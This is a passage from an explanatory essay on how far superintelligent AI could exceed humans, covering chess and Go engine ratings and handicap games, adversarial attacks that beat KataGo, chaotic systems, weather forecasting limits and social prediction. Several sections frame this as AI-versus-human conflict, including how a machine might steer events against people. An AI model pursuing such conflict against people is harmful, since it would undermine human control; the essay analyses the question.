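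Draws also compress the top of the rating scale. If a fraction D of the games between two players are draws, the stronger player can score at most 1 − D/2, even by winning all the others. When 90% of games are draws, the maximum score is 55%, which corresponds to a rating lead of 35 points. An engine that drew nine out of ten games against a perfect player would therefore be rated at most 35 points below it.

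The effect is already large among engines. In *Diary STC rating list*, Schröder tested a January 2026 build of Stockfish in 27,000 games against other engines. It won 8,937, lost 1,358 and drew the remaining 62%. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points over its opponents. Without the draws, its lead would be 327 points. Testers often start engine games from openings that favour one side, partly to reduce draws, so the choice of openings also affects the ratings.

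Measured by results from balanced positions, engines have little room to improve. Humans have much more, because they lose to engines far more often than they draw. Frequent draws between engines do not prove that their play is nearly perfect, since a player may be able to make several slightly inferior moves and still draw.

### Does chess show diminishing returns?

In the previous post in the Princeton CITP series, Felten used chess to question the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines at an ever faster rate. Computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms had both grown exponentially for more than 30 years, but Elo ratings had risen in a straight line, so chess strength had grown roughly with the logarithm of these inputs. If designing machines is similar, each further gain in a machine's intelligence would add less to its ability to design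 the next one. Felten calculates that if the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of current intelligence, intelligence at time T grows like T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. He thinks this is very plausible but says nobody can know.

Thompson and colleagues confirm the pattern in chess with programs from 1957 to 2019. Their figure for Go is almost the same, at 246 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Each gain of about 240 points takes ten times as much computing power as the last, so returns diminish steeply on the Elo scale.

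It is less clear whether Elo is the right scale. Felten acknowledges that anyone can turn a straight line into an exponential curve by choosing another unit, but he defends Elo because chess organisations use it to divide human players into evenly spaced classes. The choice of unit matters less than how much a lead improves a player's results. Under the Elo formula, the 242-point lead from ten times the computing power multiplies the ratio of the player's expected score to the opponent's by 10^(242/400), or about four. This is still a diminishing return, but in a competitive task, returns that look poor on one scale can be enough to win nearly every time. A player with a thousand times as much computing power would expect to score more than 98%.

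The relationship also doesn't clearly separate the effect of computing power from that of better programming, because the two improved together. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess performance to computing power. But they also cite a study that found a modern program on an ordinary 1994 PC would have matched Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 specialised chips to beat him in 1997.

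Felten's straight line is also evidence that humans were not near the limit. If they had been, engines would have improved more slowly as they approached the world champion's level, but they kept improving at about the same rate as they passed it.

### What Go players learned from engines

Go is much harder for computers than chess. After each side has made one move, a chess game can be in 400 positions and a Go game in about 130,000. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go. Nineteen years later, in 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as the chess computer Deep Blue, according to Thompson and colleagues.

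DeepMind's ratings give some idea of how much room there was above Lee. It rated the version of AlphaGo that beat him at 3,739. In 2017 it rated AlphaGo Zero, which had learned entirely by playing against itself, at 5,185, and AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the older version. A gap of 1,446 points means the weaker side should win about one game in 4,000. This figure is approximate, because DeepMind derived the ratings largely from games between closely related programs. The rules of Go usually give White a half-point that breaks ties, so there are almost no draws and ratings can spread further apart than they do in chess.

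Nobody knows how far AlphaGo Zero was from perfect play, but professionals soon concluded that they had been further from it than they thought. Ke Jie, the top-ranked player at the time, lost to a version of AlphaGo in online games around New Year 2017 and wrote that perhaps no human had come near the truth of Go. Teachers had long warned against invading a corner early at the 3-3 point, because it gains a little territory and gives the opponent a strong position facing the centre. But engines did it often, and within a few years professionals were doing it routinely.

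In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and three colleagues used a Go engine to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They compared the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the engine's own choice. The quality of human moves changed little for decades, then rose after engines overtook humans. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and the quality of these new moves improved.

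Some of this improvement probably comes from memorisation. Players can memorise the openings an engine plays most often, and another engine that evaluates moves similarly will rate those openings highly. But human brains were the same in 2021 as in 2015, so the players' earlier level cannot have been the limit of how well humans could play. Over centuries of study, people who devoted their lives to the game had missed good moves that humans could learn once they had seen them.

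### How far do games resemble other tasks?

In *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman (2025) points out that chess engines cannot do a lifetime of human work in a second, as a cheap smartphone can with multiplication. He thinks this is because chess depends partly on recognising complex patterns, which brains do well, and partly on checking thousands of possible sequences of moves, which they do badly.

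Games make it easy for machines to reach high levels. The rules are simple and complete, so a program can play millions of practice games without waiting for anything in the outside world, and the final score captures everything that counts as success. A program that designs drugs may have to wait months for an experimental result, and one that advises a government may never get feedback on whether its advice was good. Machines might therefore be slow to exceed people in such work, even if there is a lot of room for improvement above human ability.

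Clear rules, easy access to practice and prompt feedback help humans too, and chess and Go players have had all three for centuries. If they still fell well short of perfect play, people in fields with vague and delayed feedback could easily be further from the limit in their own work.

However, the games that people study are not a fair sample of tasks. A game stops being interesting once adults can play it perfectly, so nobody holds a world championship in noughts and crosses. Professionals play games that are hard enough to leave room for improvement. Chess and Go also involve no hidden information or chance, so in principle a better player can always find the best move. Investors and intelligence analysts face some error that no amount of skill can remove, so the best possible performance in their work may be much closer to what people already achieve.

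## How large a head start offsets a large gap in skill?

The best chess players would lose almost every game to a strong engine from an equal start, but the two sides in a real conflict seldom start equal. A badly led army can still win if it has ten times as many soldiers. Handicap games measure this trade-off between skill and resources. In chess, a much stronger player can give odds, which means starting without one of their pieces. The handicap at which both players score equally shows how much material the difference in skill is worth.

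Most of the recent evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, a free engine that volunteers develop. Versions of Leela that start with pieces missing played more than a million games on Lichess.org in about two years, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The same post rates the handicap of giving up a pawn as 1, a knight as about 3, a rook as about 4 and the queen as about 8. Between two masters, an extra knight normally decides the game.

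### Giving grandmasters a piece

Ordinary chess engines that started a knight down used to struggle against grandmasters, except in very fast games. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, the grandmaster David Smerdon describes blundering and losing his first game against the engine Komodo, then clearly winning the match. Komodo Dragon later had the best record at this handicap in games of about 15 minutes a side. It won three games, drew eight and lost ten, scoring a third of the possible points (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*).

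Leela did no better at first, losing by seven points to three in March 2024 when it played without one of its knights against David Navara, a leading Czech grandmaster. The developers then retrained it for handicap play. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that in December Leela won a match against Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's.

The table also includes the main results since then. A time limit of 3+2 gives the human three minutes for the game plus two seconds for each move. Leela usually moves within a second or two, however long the human has.

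| Human player | Piece Leela gave up | Time limit | Human's points | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navara, March 2024 | Knight | 3+1 to 5+3 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15+10 | 3 of 18 | 17% |
| Liang, December 2024 | Knight | 3+2 | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Longer games | 2.5 of 4 | 63% |
| Benjamin, to January 2025 | Knight | 10+3 | 8 of 77 | 10% |
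| Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | 60+30 | 4.5 of 8 | 56% |
| Caruana, January 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 0.5 of 9 | 6% |
| Nakamura, May 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 2 of 16 | 13% |
| Nakamura, mid-2025 | Rook | 3+2 | 4.5 of 14 | 32% |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90+30 | 9 of 31 | 29% |
| Xiong, March 2026 | Queen, in return for a knight | 3+1 | 20 of 34 | 59% |

Fabiano Caruana was ranked second in the world when he lost. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players alive, planned to play three games but kept going because he wanted a second win, which he didn't get. He still did better than other players in the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games without winning any. These figures come from *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman (2025), who runs the handicap versions of Leela on his home computers. When Nakamura returned to play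 with an extra rook, he expected the bigger handicap to make more of a difference and was surprised to lose again, according to Kaufman (2025) in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

Jeffery Xiong, another elite grandmaster, was the only player to win a $300 prize for beating a version of Leela that gave up its queen for a knight. Several other grandmasters tried at the same time limit and did not come close to an even score, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

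### What thinking time is worth

The results of Joel Benjamin, a former United States champion who was 60 at the time, show how much thinking time matters. In ten-minute games with an extra knight, he won one, drew 14 and lost 62. According to the TalkChess thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, he had about seven times as long to think in his official match (Kaufman, 2024), and he won two games, drew five and lost one (Blass, 2025).

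By a rough estimate, having more time to think helped the humans far more than getting an extra rook instead of an extra knight. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela played without a rook and still performed like a player rated 2909. With the same handicap in Jerusalem, where the humans had at least 90 minutes each, it performed like one rated 2321, almost 600 Elo points lower. By comparison, the Leela Chess Zero team estimates that in slow games a player needs a rating of about 2600 to break even against Leela with an extra knight and about 2400 with an extra rook, a difference of about 200 points.

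These figures are approximate. With 31 games, the margin of error is 100 points or more in either direction, and many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers whose official ratings were probably below their actual strength. Casual online games are even less reliable. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a LessWrong post that graphs Leela's results, suggests that these games overstate Leela's strength, possibly because people who start winning often stop or choose a harder handicap, and because people tend to copy Leela's fast pace. The Jerusalem tournament offered prize money for wins and draws, which gave its players a reason to take their time.

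### Why it helps to expect mistakes

A casual chess player can often beat ordinary Stockfish if it starts without its queen. Against the version of Leela built for that handicap, a human needs to be nearly as strong as an international master, the title below grandmaster, to score 50% in blitz. The difference comes from how the two programs choose their moves.

Suppose an engine is a knight down and has two moves to choose from. After the first, the opponent has a slow but easy win. After the second, one reply wins at once for the opponent and every other reply loses. A conventional engine values a move by the opponent's best reply, so it chooses the first move, which at least prolongs the game. But if the opponent finds the winning reply only 30% of the time, the second move wins seven games out of ten. The two ways of valuing a move are:

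value against perfect replies = the lowest of v₁, v₂, v₃, …

value against a fallible opponent = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

where each v is the engine's result after one possible reply and each p is the chance that the opponent plays it.

Leela's developers approximated the second method through training. They had Leela play handicap games against an engine that imitates strong human players, then trained its neural network on thousands of positions from those games. The network could then learn which winning positions such opponents tend to spoil.

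As a result, Leela plays better when it searches further, but only up to a point, as Kaufman (2025) explained in the Benjamin thread. A very deep search finds the refutation of every trap and evaluates all moves as losing, so Leela picks the move that would hold out longest against a perfect opponent. Kaufman's team therefore limited it to about 20,000 positions per move when it gave a knight and only 800 when it gave the queen. After Benjamin won the first two games, they raised the knight limit to 30,000 because they reasoned that he had time to see through shallower traps. Leela won one of the remaining games and lost none, though five games are weak evidence.

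Uri Blass, a regular on the forum, objected that a search that gets worse with depth must be badly designed, and that a correct one would weigh each reply by how likely the opponent is to play it. Kaufman agreed, but said nobody had yet found a better search for these games. Leela's results so far are therefore a lower bound on what an engine could achieve with a piece missing. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that an engine could also improve by studying a particular opponent's past games to predict that person's mistakes.

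### How the side with more material wins

Navara prepared for his match by playing through more than 250 games. He drew up five rules, including to exchange queens when possible and to keep the position simple and quiet (Sadler 2024, *GM David Navara*).

Exchanges help the side that is ahead because they make its lead proportionally larger. A player with nine units of material against eight has an eighth more. If each side loses four units, the player has five against four, which is a quarter more. Exchanges also leave fewer traps to overlook. Leela avoids most exchanges for the same reasons, although Sadler noticed that it will trade off a well-placed enemy piece to cramp the rest.

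Even with a large lead, a player needs a long run of good moves to win. In the challenge that Xiong won, human victories took more than 70 moves on average. A player who makes a serious mistake on 1% of moves will make at least one in about half of games that long. In Jerusalem, every human who won with an extra rook scored at least 97% on Lichess's measure of accuracy, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's. Some players lost despite scoring above 90%.

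### Handicap stones in Go

In Go, the weaker player gets a head start by placing extra stones on the board before play begins. Amateurs use handicaps of up to nine stones. Professionals had long guessed that they would need two or three stones against a perfect player.

In January 2018 Fine Art, an engine built by the Chinese company Tencent, beat Ke Jie after giving him a two-stone handicap. In December 2019 the South Korean engine HanDol played two games against Lee Sedol with the same handicap, and each side won one. These results show that two stones no longer guarantee a top professional a win against an engine, but three games are too few to establish how many stones would offset the gap in skill.

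Two stones is a small head start in Go, where each side usually places more than a hundred. The best engines beat the best humans in nearly every even game, but a few free moves may be enough to cancel that advantage. A large gap in win rate can therefore correspond to a modest gap in resources, measured here in extra moves.

### Beating a stronger engine without a head start

The weaker side can sometimes win an even game by finding a flaw in the stronger one. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well by normal standards. It steered the game towards positions where stones formed a closed loop, in which KataGo failed to detect that a large group was in danger.

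People could learn the attack too. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it without a computer's help during play to win 14 of 15 games against a superhuman engine. The attack also worked against engines the researchers had not used to develop it.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this did not solve the problem. New attacking programs beat the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, and one of them won 91% of its games with a different trick that made KataGo repeatedly give away two stones. KataGo used a fairly shallow search of 512 steps per move in those games, and the trick worked less well when KataGo searched further. A human expert reproduced the attacks.

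A player can be far better than every human on average and still have weaknesses that a human can exploit. Pelrine exploited a flaw that a computer had found by playing a great many games against a copy of KataGo that could not adapt. The attackers had a head start in information instead of material. An opponent that kept learning, or that nobody could copy and study, would have been harder to beat this way.

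### People with engines of their own

Access to a chess engine can also offset a gap in skill. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. The computers had removed much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

For some years, a person working with a chess engine could play better than the engine alone. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of humans and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in directing the programs and comparing the moves they suggested. Engines at the time misjudged some positions in ways that a careful person could notice.

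Any human contribution is now much harder to see. Correspondence chess players may use engines and can spend days on a move, and well over four-fifths of the games in recent world championship finals have been draws. As with games between engines, this many draws doesn't prove that nobody could play better, but whatever people add now rarely wins a game.

Access to an engine helps a weak player more than an extra queen does. Someone who loses to Leela even when given an extra queen could draw most games against it from an even start by copying Stockfish's moves.

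### How conflicts differ from board games

How much material offsets a gap in skill depends on the game, how long the weaker side has to think, and how far it can simplify the position, so we can't infer from chess how many soldiers or dollars would offset a given advantage in intelligence. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* claims only that playing Leela is a good corrective for people who assume that structural advantages usually beat intelligence in a conflict. The results support this, but they also show that a large enough advantage wins and that people can learn to use it.

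Business and war differ from chess in two ways that favour the more skilled side. First, a chess player cannot gain new pieces except by promoting a pawn. In business or war, a more capable side can turn a small stock of resources into a larger one by inventing something or winning allies, so an opponent's head start may not last. Second, both chess players see the whole board, whereas a general or chief executive can deceive an opponent about their own resources and plans.

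Other differences between chess and the real world favour the side with more resources. Chance can ruin a brilliant plan in the real world, especially one that depends on a long series of correct guesses. A chess player with a head start may also have to play 70 careful moves to make it count, because the rules allow no shortcut, while the stronger side in a war can use its advantage immediately if it can destroy the enemy's supplies on the first day.

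The people who beat Leela had also practised against it. Benjamin played hundreds of handicap games against it before his match, and Xiong had a losing record on his first day. Both could lose without much harm, work out why, and try again against much the same opponent, whereas a government facing a new kind of adversary may have to succeed on its first attempt.

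## What can nobody predict, however intelligent?

Generals, investors and farmers, unlike chess players, have to act on guesses about a partly random world, and some of what they want to know may be impossible for any mind to work out. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an article for AI Impacts, search chaotic systems for tasks that even a superintelligent system would do badly. Chaotic systems can be impossible to predict even with unlimited computing power, unlike problems that are hard because they need too much computation.

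### How errors grow

In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting state grows exponentially:

error after time t = ε₀ × e^(λt)

Here ε₀ is the error at the start, e is about 2.718, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. A forecast stays useful until its error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate, a. Solving for the time gives

useful forecast time = ln(a/ε₀)/λ.

Measuring the starting state k times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by ln(k)/λ. If errors double every day, a tenfold improvement in precision adds about 3.3 days. The next tenfold improvement adds only the same amount, although it is probably much harder to achieve.

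An idealised pinball machine shows how severe this can be. Three round discs, each with a radius of 2 centimetres, stand 5 centimetres apart on a frictionless table, and a ball bounces between them. Suppose the ball arrives a tiny distance d to one side of its expected path. Because the disc is curved, the ball meets a surface that is tilted by an extra angle of at least d/R, where R is the disc's radius. The bounce doubles that angle. By the time the ball has crossed the gap L to the next disc, it is at least 2Ld/R away from where it should be, so

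growth in error per collision = 2L/R = (2 × 5)/2 = 5.

A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three collisions before the error is as large as a disc's radius. A machine that is a million times more precise, to within the width of an atom, can predict about twelve. The gain is ln(1,000,000)/ln(5), or fewer than nine collisions. Going below the width of an atom doesn't help, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. More intelligence can't supply information that no instrument can measure, and Heninger and Johnson conclude that limits of this kind apply to any intelligence.

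*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, reports the same pattern in an even simpler system. A number x changes once a second, and each new value is the last one squared, minus 1.9. Someone who knows the starting value to within a ten-billionth can predict x for 49 seconds. With a million times more precision, the forecast lasts 74 seconds. The paper also gives an example of three bodies orbiting one another under gravity. Improving the precision from the width of an atom to about the smallest length that has meaning in physics extends the forecast from 31 minutes to just under three hours.

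The paper concludes that superintelligent machines might be only slightly better than humans at predicting and planning. That goes further than the calculations justify, because a planner rarely needs to know the exact state of a system. In the first example, x always stays between −2 and 2, and anyone can predict that without a precise measurement. The paper also acknowledges that a machine could dominate trading if it could predict stock prices five seconds further ahead than its rivals.

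Heninger and Johnson agree that some features of chaotic systems stay predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but the average rainfall in a typical year is easy to estimate. They think a superintelligent system could be better than people at finding such patterns. In some chaotic systems, however, the averages themselves change chaotically.

### Steering instead of predicting

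Good pinball players can get very high scores even though nobody can predict the ball's path very far ahead. Instead of trying to predict a dozen bounces, they catch the ball with a flipper, hold it still and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They keep it away from the parts of the table where its path is chaotic. The best players can reportedly continue until they are too tired to go on.

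Frequent small corrections can also control the ball in the chaotic part of the table. Suppose a machine measures the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre after every collision and can nudge it back on course. The error grows to about half a millimetre by the next collision, and the machine then removes most of it. This can keep the ball bouncing between the discs indefinitely, although nobody could have predicted its thirteenth bounce from its launch. Engineers use fast feedback of this kind to hold turbulent plasma in experimental fusion reactors, from which it would otherwise escape within milliseconds. A pendulum can even balance upside down without any prediction if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

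People who think that chaos is no obstacle to a superintelligent system add that humans manage to plan even though some systems are unpredictable, so chaos doesn't make planning impossible. Showing that humans are near the limit would require showing that they have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, and continued scientific progress suggests that they haven't. In a conflict with people, a machine would only have to predict or steer events better than they do, which doesn't require overcoming the laws of physics.

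To steer a system, though, a controller has to detect and correct errors before they grow too large, and it needs a way to act on the system. A machine that could watch the pinball table but not touch the flippers could not steer the ball. John von Neumann, one of the inventors of the modern computer, hoped that people would learn to control the weather with small pushes at its unstable points. But to choose the right push, someone has to predict how a storm would develop both with it and without it. A push made today will change the weather a month from now, but nobody can aim it at a particular result without being able to forecast that far ahead.

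The pinball calculation shows that there is a limit to how well anyone can predict a system that is left alone. The replies show that an agent can often succeed without such predictions, by intervening quickly or by choosing a path where less can go wrong. Neither side has measured how much of war, business or politics an agent could steer this way, especially when other people are trying to steer it too.

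### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Researchers have studied the limits of prediction more thoroughly for weather than for almost any other chaotic system. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual two-week limit to a 1966 report. That limit was an extrapolation from an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days.

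In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason for a limit. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains it with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose that the model gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes lets it represent smaller movements of air, but errors in small movements grow faster than errors in large ones. If they grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only half as much time as before. Halving the boxes again adds a quarter, and so on:

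7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

This is a stricter limit than the one in pinball. With ordinary chaos, forecasters can always predict further ahead by measuring more precisely. If Lorenz was right, there is a fixed limit to how far ahead they can predict unless their measurements are perfect. Palmer noted in 2024 that nobody knew whether this follows rigorously from the equations for the movement of air.

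Simulations support a limit of this sort. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig ran sets of five forecasts from slightly different starting states in a physics-based model, then shrank the differences in stages to a thousandth of their usual size. The forecasts took steadily longer to drift apart as the differences shrank to a tenth of their usual size. Further reductions helped less and less, and the useful range levelled off at 12 or 13 days. The exact figure depends on how much disagreement between forecasts a user will accept, and Selz and Craig acknowledge that their threshold is arbitrary.

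The other estimates in the table come from earlier research that Vonich and Hakim review. These estimates are based on different measures of a useful forecast, which is partly why they vary.

| Basis of the estimate | Useful range |
|---|---|
| Errors that doubled every five days in a 1960s model | About 14 days |
| Selz and Craig's physics model, with tiny starting errors | 12–13 days |
| Today's starting errors cut tenfold, outside the tropics | About 15 days |
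| Nearly identical starts in detailed models, outside the tropics | 17 days |
| The same experiments in the tropics | More than 20 days |
| Averages of many forecasts | About 23 days |

Craig and Selz estimate in their slides *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction* that forecasts outside the tropics could extend about one week further than they do now before reaching the limit of predictability. They see the most potential for improvement in data assimilation, which combines observations with a model to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. Eos' *AI Meets Its Match* likewise reports that measurement errors limit forecasts today, and that the butterfly effect (the rapid growth of tiny errors) is negligible by comparison. A more intelligent forecaster might make better use of existing observations, but gaining the full week probably requires more or better instruments.

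### What machine learning has changed

Machine-learning models predict the weather from patterns in about 40 years of records, without solving the equations of physics. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a set of 51 such forecasts alongside its physics-based system since July 2025, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures (ECMWF, 2025).

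Researchers at the University at Albany checked the predictions of Google's hurricane model for 385 tropical cyclones between June 2022 and May 2026. It beat the US government's official hurricane models at every range from one to five days, and beyond one day it was about as accurate as professional forecasters, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026). But it tended to underestimate how strong the worst storms would become. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that machine-learning models in general can do worse than physics-based ones on extremes that were not in their training data.

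These gains show that forecasters had room to improve within the two-week limit, but not whether the limit is real, because the new models handle tiny errors unrealistically. Selz and Craig tested six of them on weather from June 2021, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, more precise measurements could extend the forecast range indefinitely. Others showed a limit, but it came from numerical noise, and in two models the noise disappeared on a different type of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four recent models also poorly reproduced the rapid early growth of very small errors.

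Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this flaw helps explain why the models forecast so well. They trained a model to run the weather backwards, which should be practically impossible because small errors grow very quickly when the equations run in reverse. It still predicted the past usefully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the future. They attribute this to coarse training data, which leave out small, fast movements of air, so the models learn the average effect of those movements without the errors that come with them. Among four versions of one model, the version that advanced 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that advanced one hour at a time behaved more like the real atmosphere but gave useful forecasts for only two days.

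### Forecasts made in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit by asking whether any starting state would have led to a good forecast at longer range. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind, and weather records from 2020. For each of 732 starting times, they ran a forecast, compared it with the recorded weather, and calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error. They made those changes and repeated these steps many times, gradually extending the forecast.

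The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and each of the 732 forecasts improved by at least 77%. In a smaller set optimised over 32 days, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard. The changes to the starting state were about as large as the usual errors in weather records, so they were not obviously unrealistic. Vonich and Hakim inferred that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought.

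A forecaster could not use this method, because it requires knowing the weather in advance. The method could also find a starting state whose errors cancel the model's own mistakes. To check this, the new starting states were given to a second model, Pangu-Weather. Its error fell by 21% at four days, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so much of the improvement seems to have been specific to GraphCast.

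Vonich and Hakim's next study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), makes the long-range result harder to interpret. They left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast itself in hindsight, which reduced its errors by about as much as changing the starting states had. An adjustment with only 1,536 free parameters, in a model with more than 36 million, cut the error at ten days by 71%. When they accepted changes to the starting states only if Pangu-Weather's forecast also improved, the benefit of the new starting states alone fell from 79% to 31% in GraphCast and rose from 14% to 21% in Pangu-Weather.

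Vonich and Hakim cannot say how much of the remaining gain is a real correction and how much comes from fitting the known outcome, and they are now less sure that their 30-day result means the limit is longer. Selz and Craig trust the physics-based models more on this question. The two-week limit may be too short, but nobody has shown how to find these starting states before the weather happens.

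Forecasters can look further ahead if they predict less detail. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It performed about as well as ECMWF's physics-based forecasts overall, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced experimental machine-learning forecasts for up to six weeks ahead. With such forecasts, forecasters can say that a week will probably be warmer than usual, but they can't reliably say which day will be hottest. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) describes forecasting even average conditions more than two weeks ahead as very challenging.

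### Predicting how people's lives turn out

Researchers have no equations for human lives comparable to the good ones they have for the atmosphere. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for several thousand American families when a child in the family was 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had thousands of variables about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. Their best models were barely more accurate than a simple model with four variables, and they accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in even the most predictable outcomes.

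A standard formula separates two sources of error in such predictions:

average squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

The irreducible error is the variation among people whose recorded data are identical. The learning error measures how far a model's predictions are from the best ones anybody could make with those data. A more intelligent predictor can reduce only the learning error.

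Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 of the families at length to find out why the predictions failed. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, they combined the interviews with this kind of formula and concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects that prediction error is irreducible only given a particular set of information. Someone who calls a coin toss in advance can't predict the result, but a machine that films the spinning coin may be able to before it lands. Similarly, the families' answers to a question nobody asked them might have explained some of the outcomes. The paper suggests that life trajectories may one day be trivial to predict.

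Both positions are partly right, because several limits applied to the challenge at once. A survey of a child's first nine years can't record a parent's death when the child is 12, but a better survey could have found out that a neighbour was already helping with schoolwork at nine. A few thousand families is also a small sample for learning how thousands of variables interact. Poor methods are the least likely explanation, since 160 teams would all have had to miss the same improvement. But nobody can rerun a childhood to separate the effects of missing data from those of chance. Wars and elections can't be rerun either, although contests between forecasters provide another kind of evidence there.

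The challenge also compared models with a simple formula, not with people who knew the families, so it doesn't measure how much room there is above human judgement. As in pinball, it can be possible to succeed despite poor predictions. A city that wants fewer evictions can help tenants when they fall behind on the rent, without having predicted years earlier who they would be.

### Predicting what spreads online

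Researchers can rerun a simulation, unlike a childhood. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used simulations to study cascades on Twitter, in which a post spreads as people share it with their followers. They first tried to predict the size of real cascades from information about the users, the posts and how well each user's earlier posts had spread. Their best models accounted for less than half of the variation in size.

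They then simulated posts spreading through an artificial network similar to Twitter. If the same post, starting from the same user, reaches ten people in one run and ten thousand in another, no information available at the start could have predicted the difference. This gives a ceiling:

largest predictable share = 1 − (variation between reruns of the same post)/(variation among all posts).

If the variation between reruns is 60% of the total, nobody can predict more than 40% of the variation in advance. In the simulations, this ceiling could be fairly high for a forecaster who knew exactly how appealing each post was, but a little uncertainty about a post's appeal lowered it substantially. Martin and colleagues concluded that a realistic ceiling was fairly close to the accuracy they had already achieved. They expect even lower ceilings in social systems where data are harder to obtain.

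The limit here seems to come largely from the world rather than from the forecaster's ability, although that depends on whether real posts spread as the simulated ones did. A better judge of what people will share could still come closer to the higher ceiling. The estimate applies only to predictions made before a post begins to spread, and a forecaster who watches the first hour has more information. A company that runs a social network can also choose which posts to show people, and so cause a cascade that it could not have predicted.

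## Are the best human forecasters near the limit of accuracy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think trained forecasters are already close to the irreducible error. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they therefore predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

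Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disagrees with most of the essay, but in July 2026 he wrote that he had thought about this prediction longer than any other in it and had found no decisive refutation. He proposed using it as a test. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then levels off, he thinks the human level may be special, perhaps in other skills too. If AI far surpasses them, he thinks we should worry that it will do the same in other skills. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two, by July 2028.

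### How the Brier score works

Forecasters usually give a probability, so a single outcome rarely proves them right or wrong. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between their probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, with 0 for perfect foresight and 0.25 for always saying 50%.

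Suppose an event has a true chance p and a forecaster says f. Her expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

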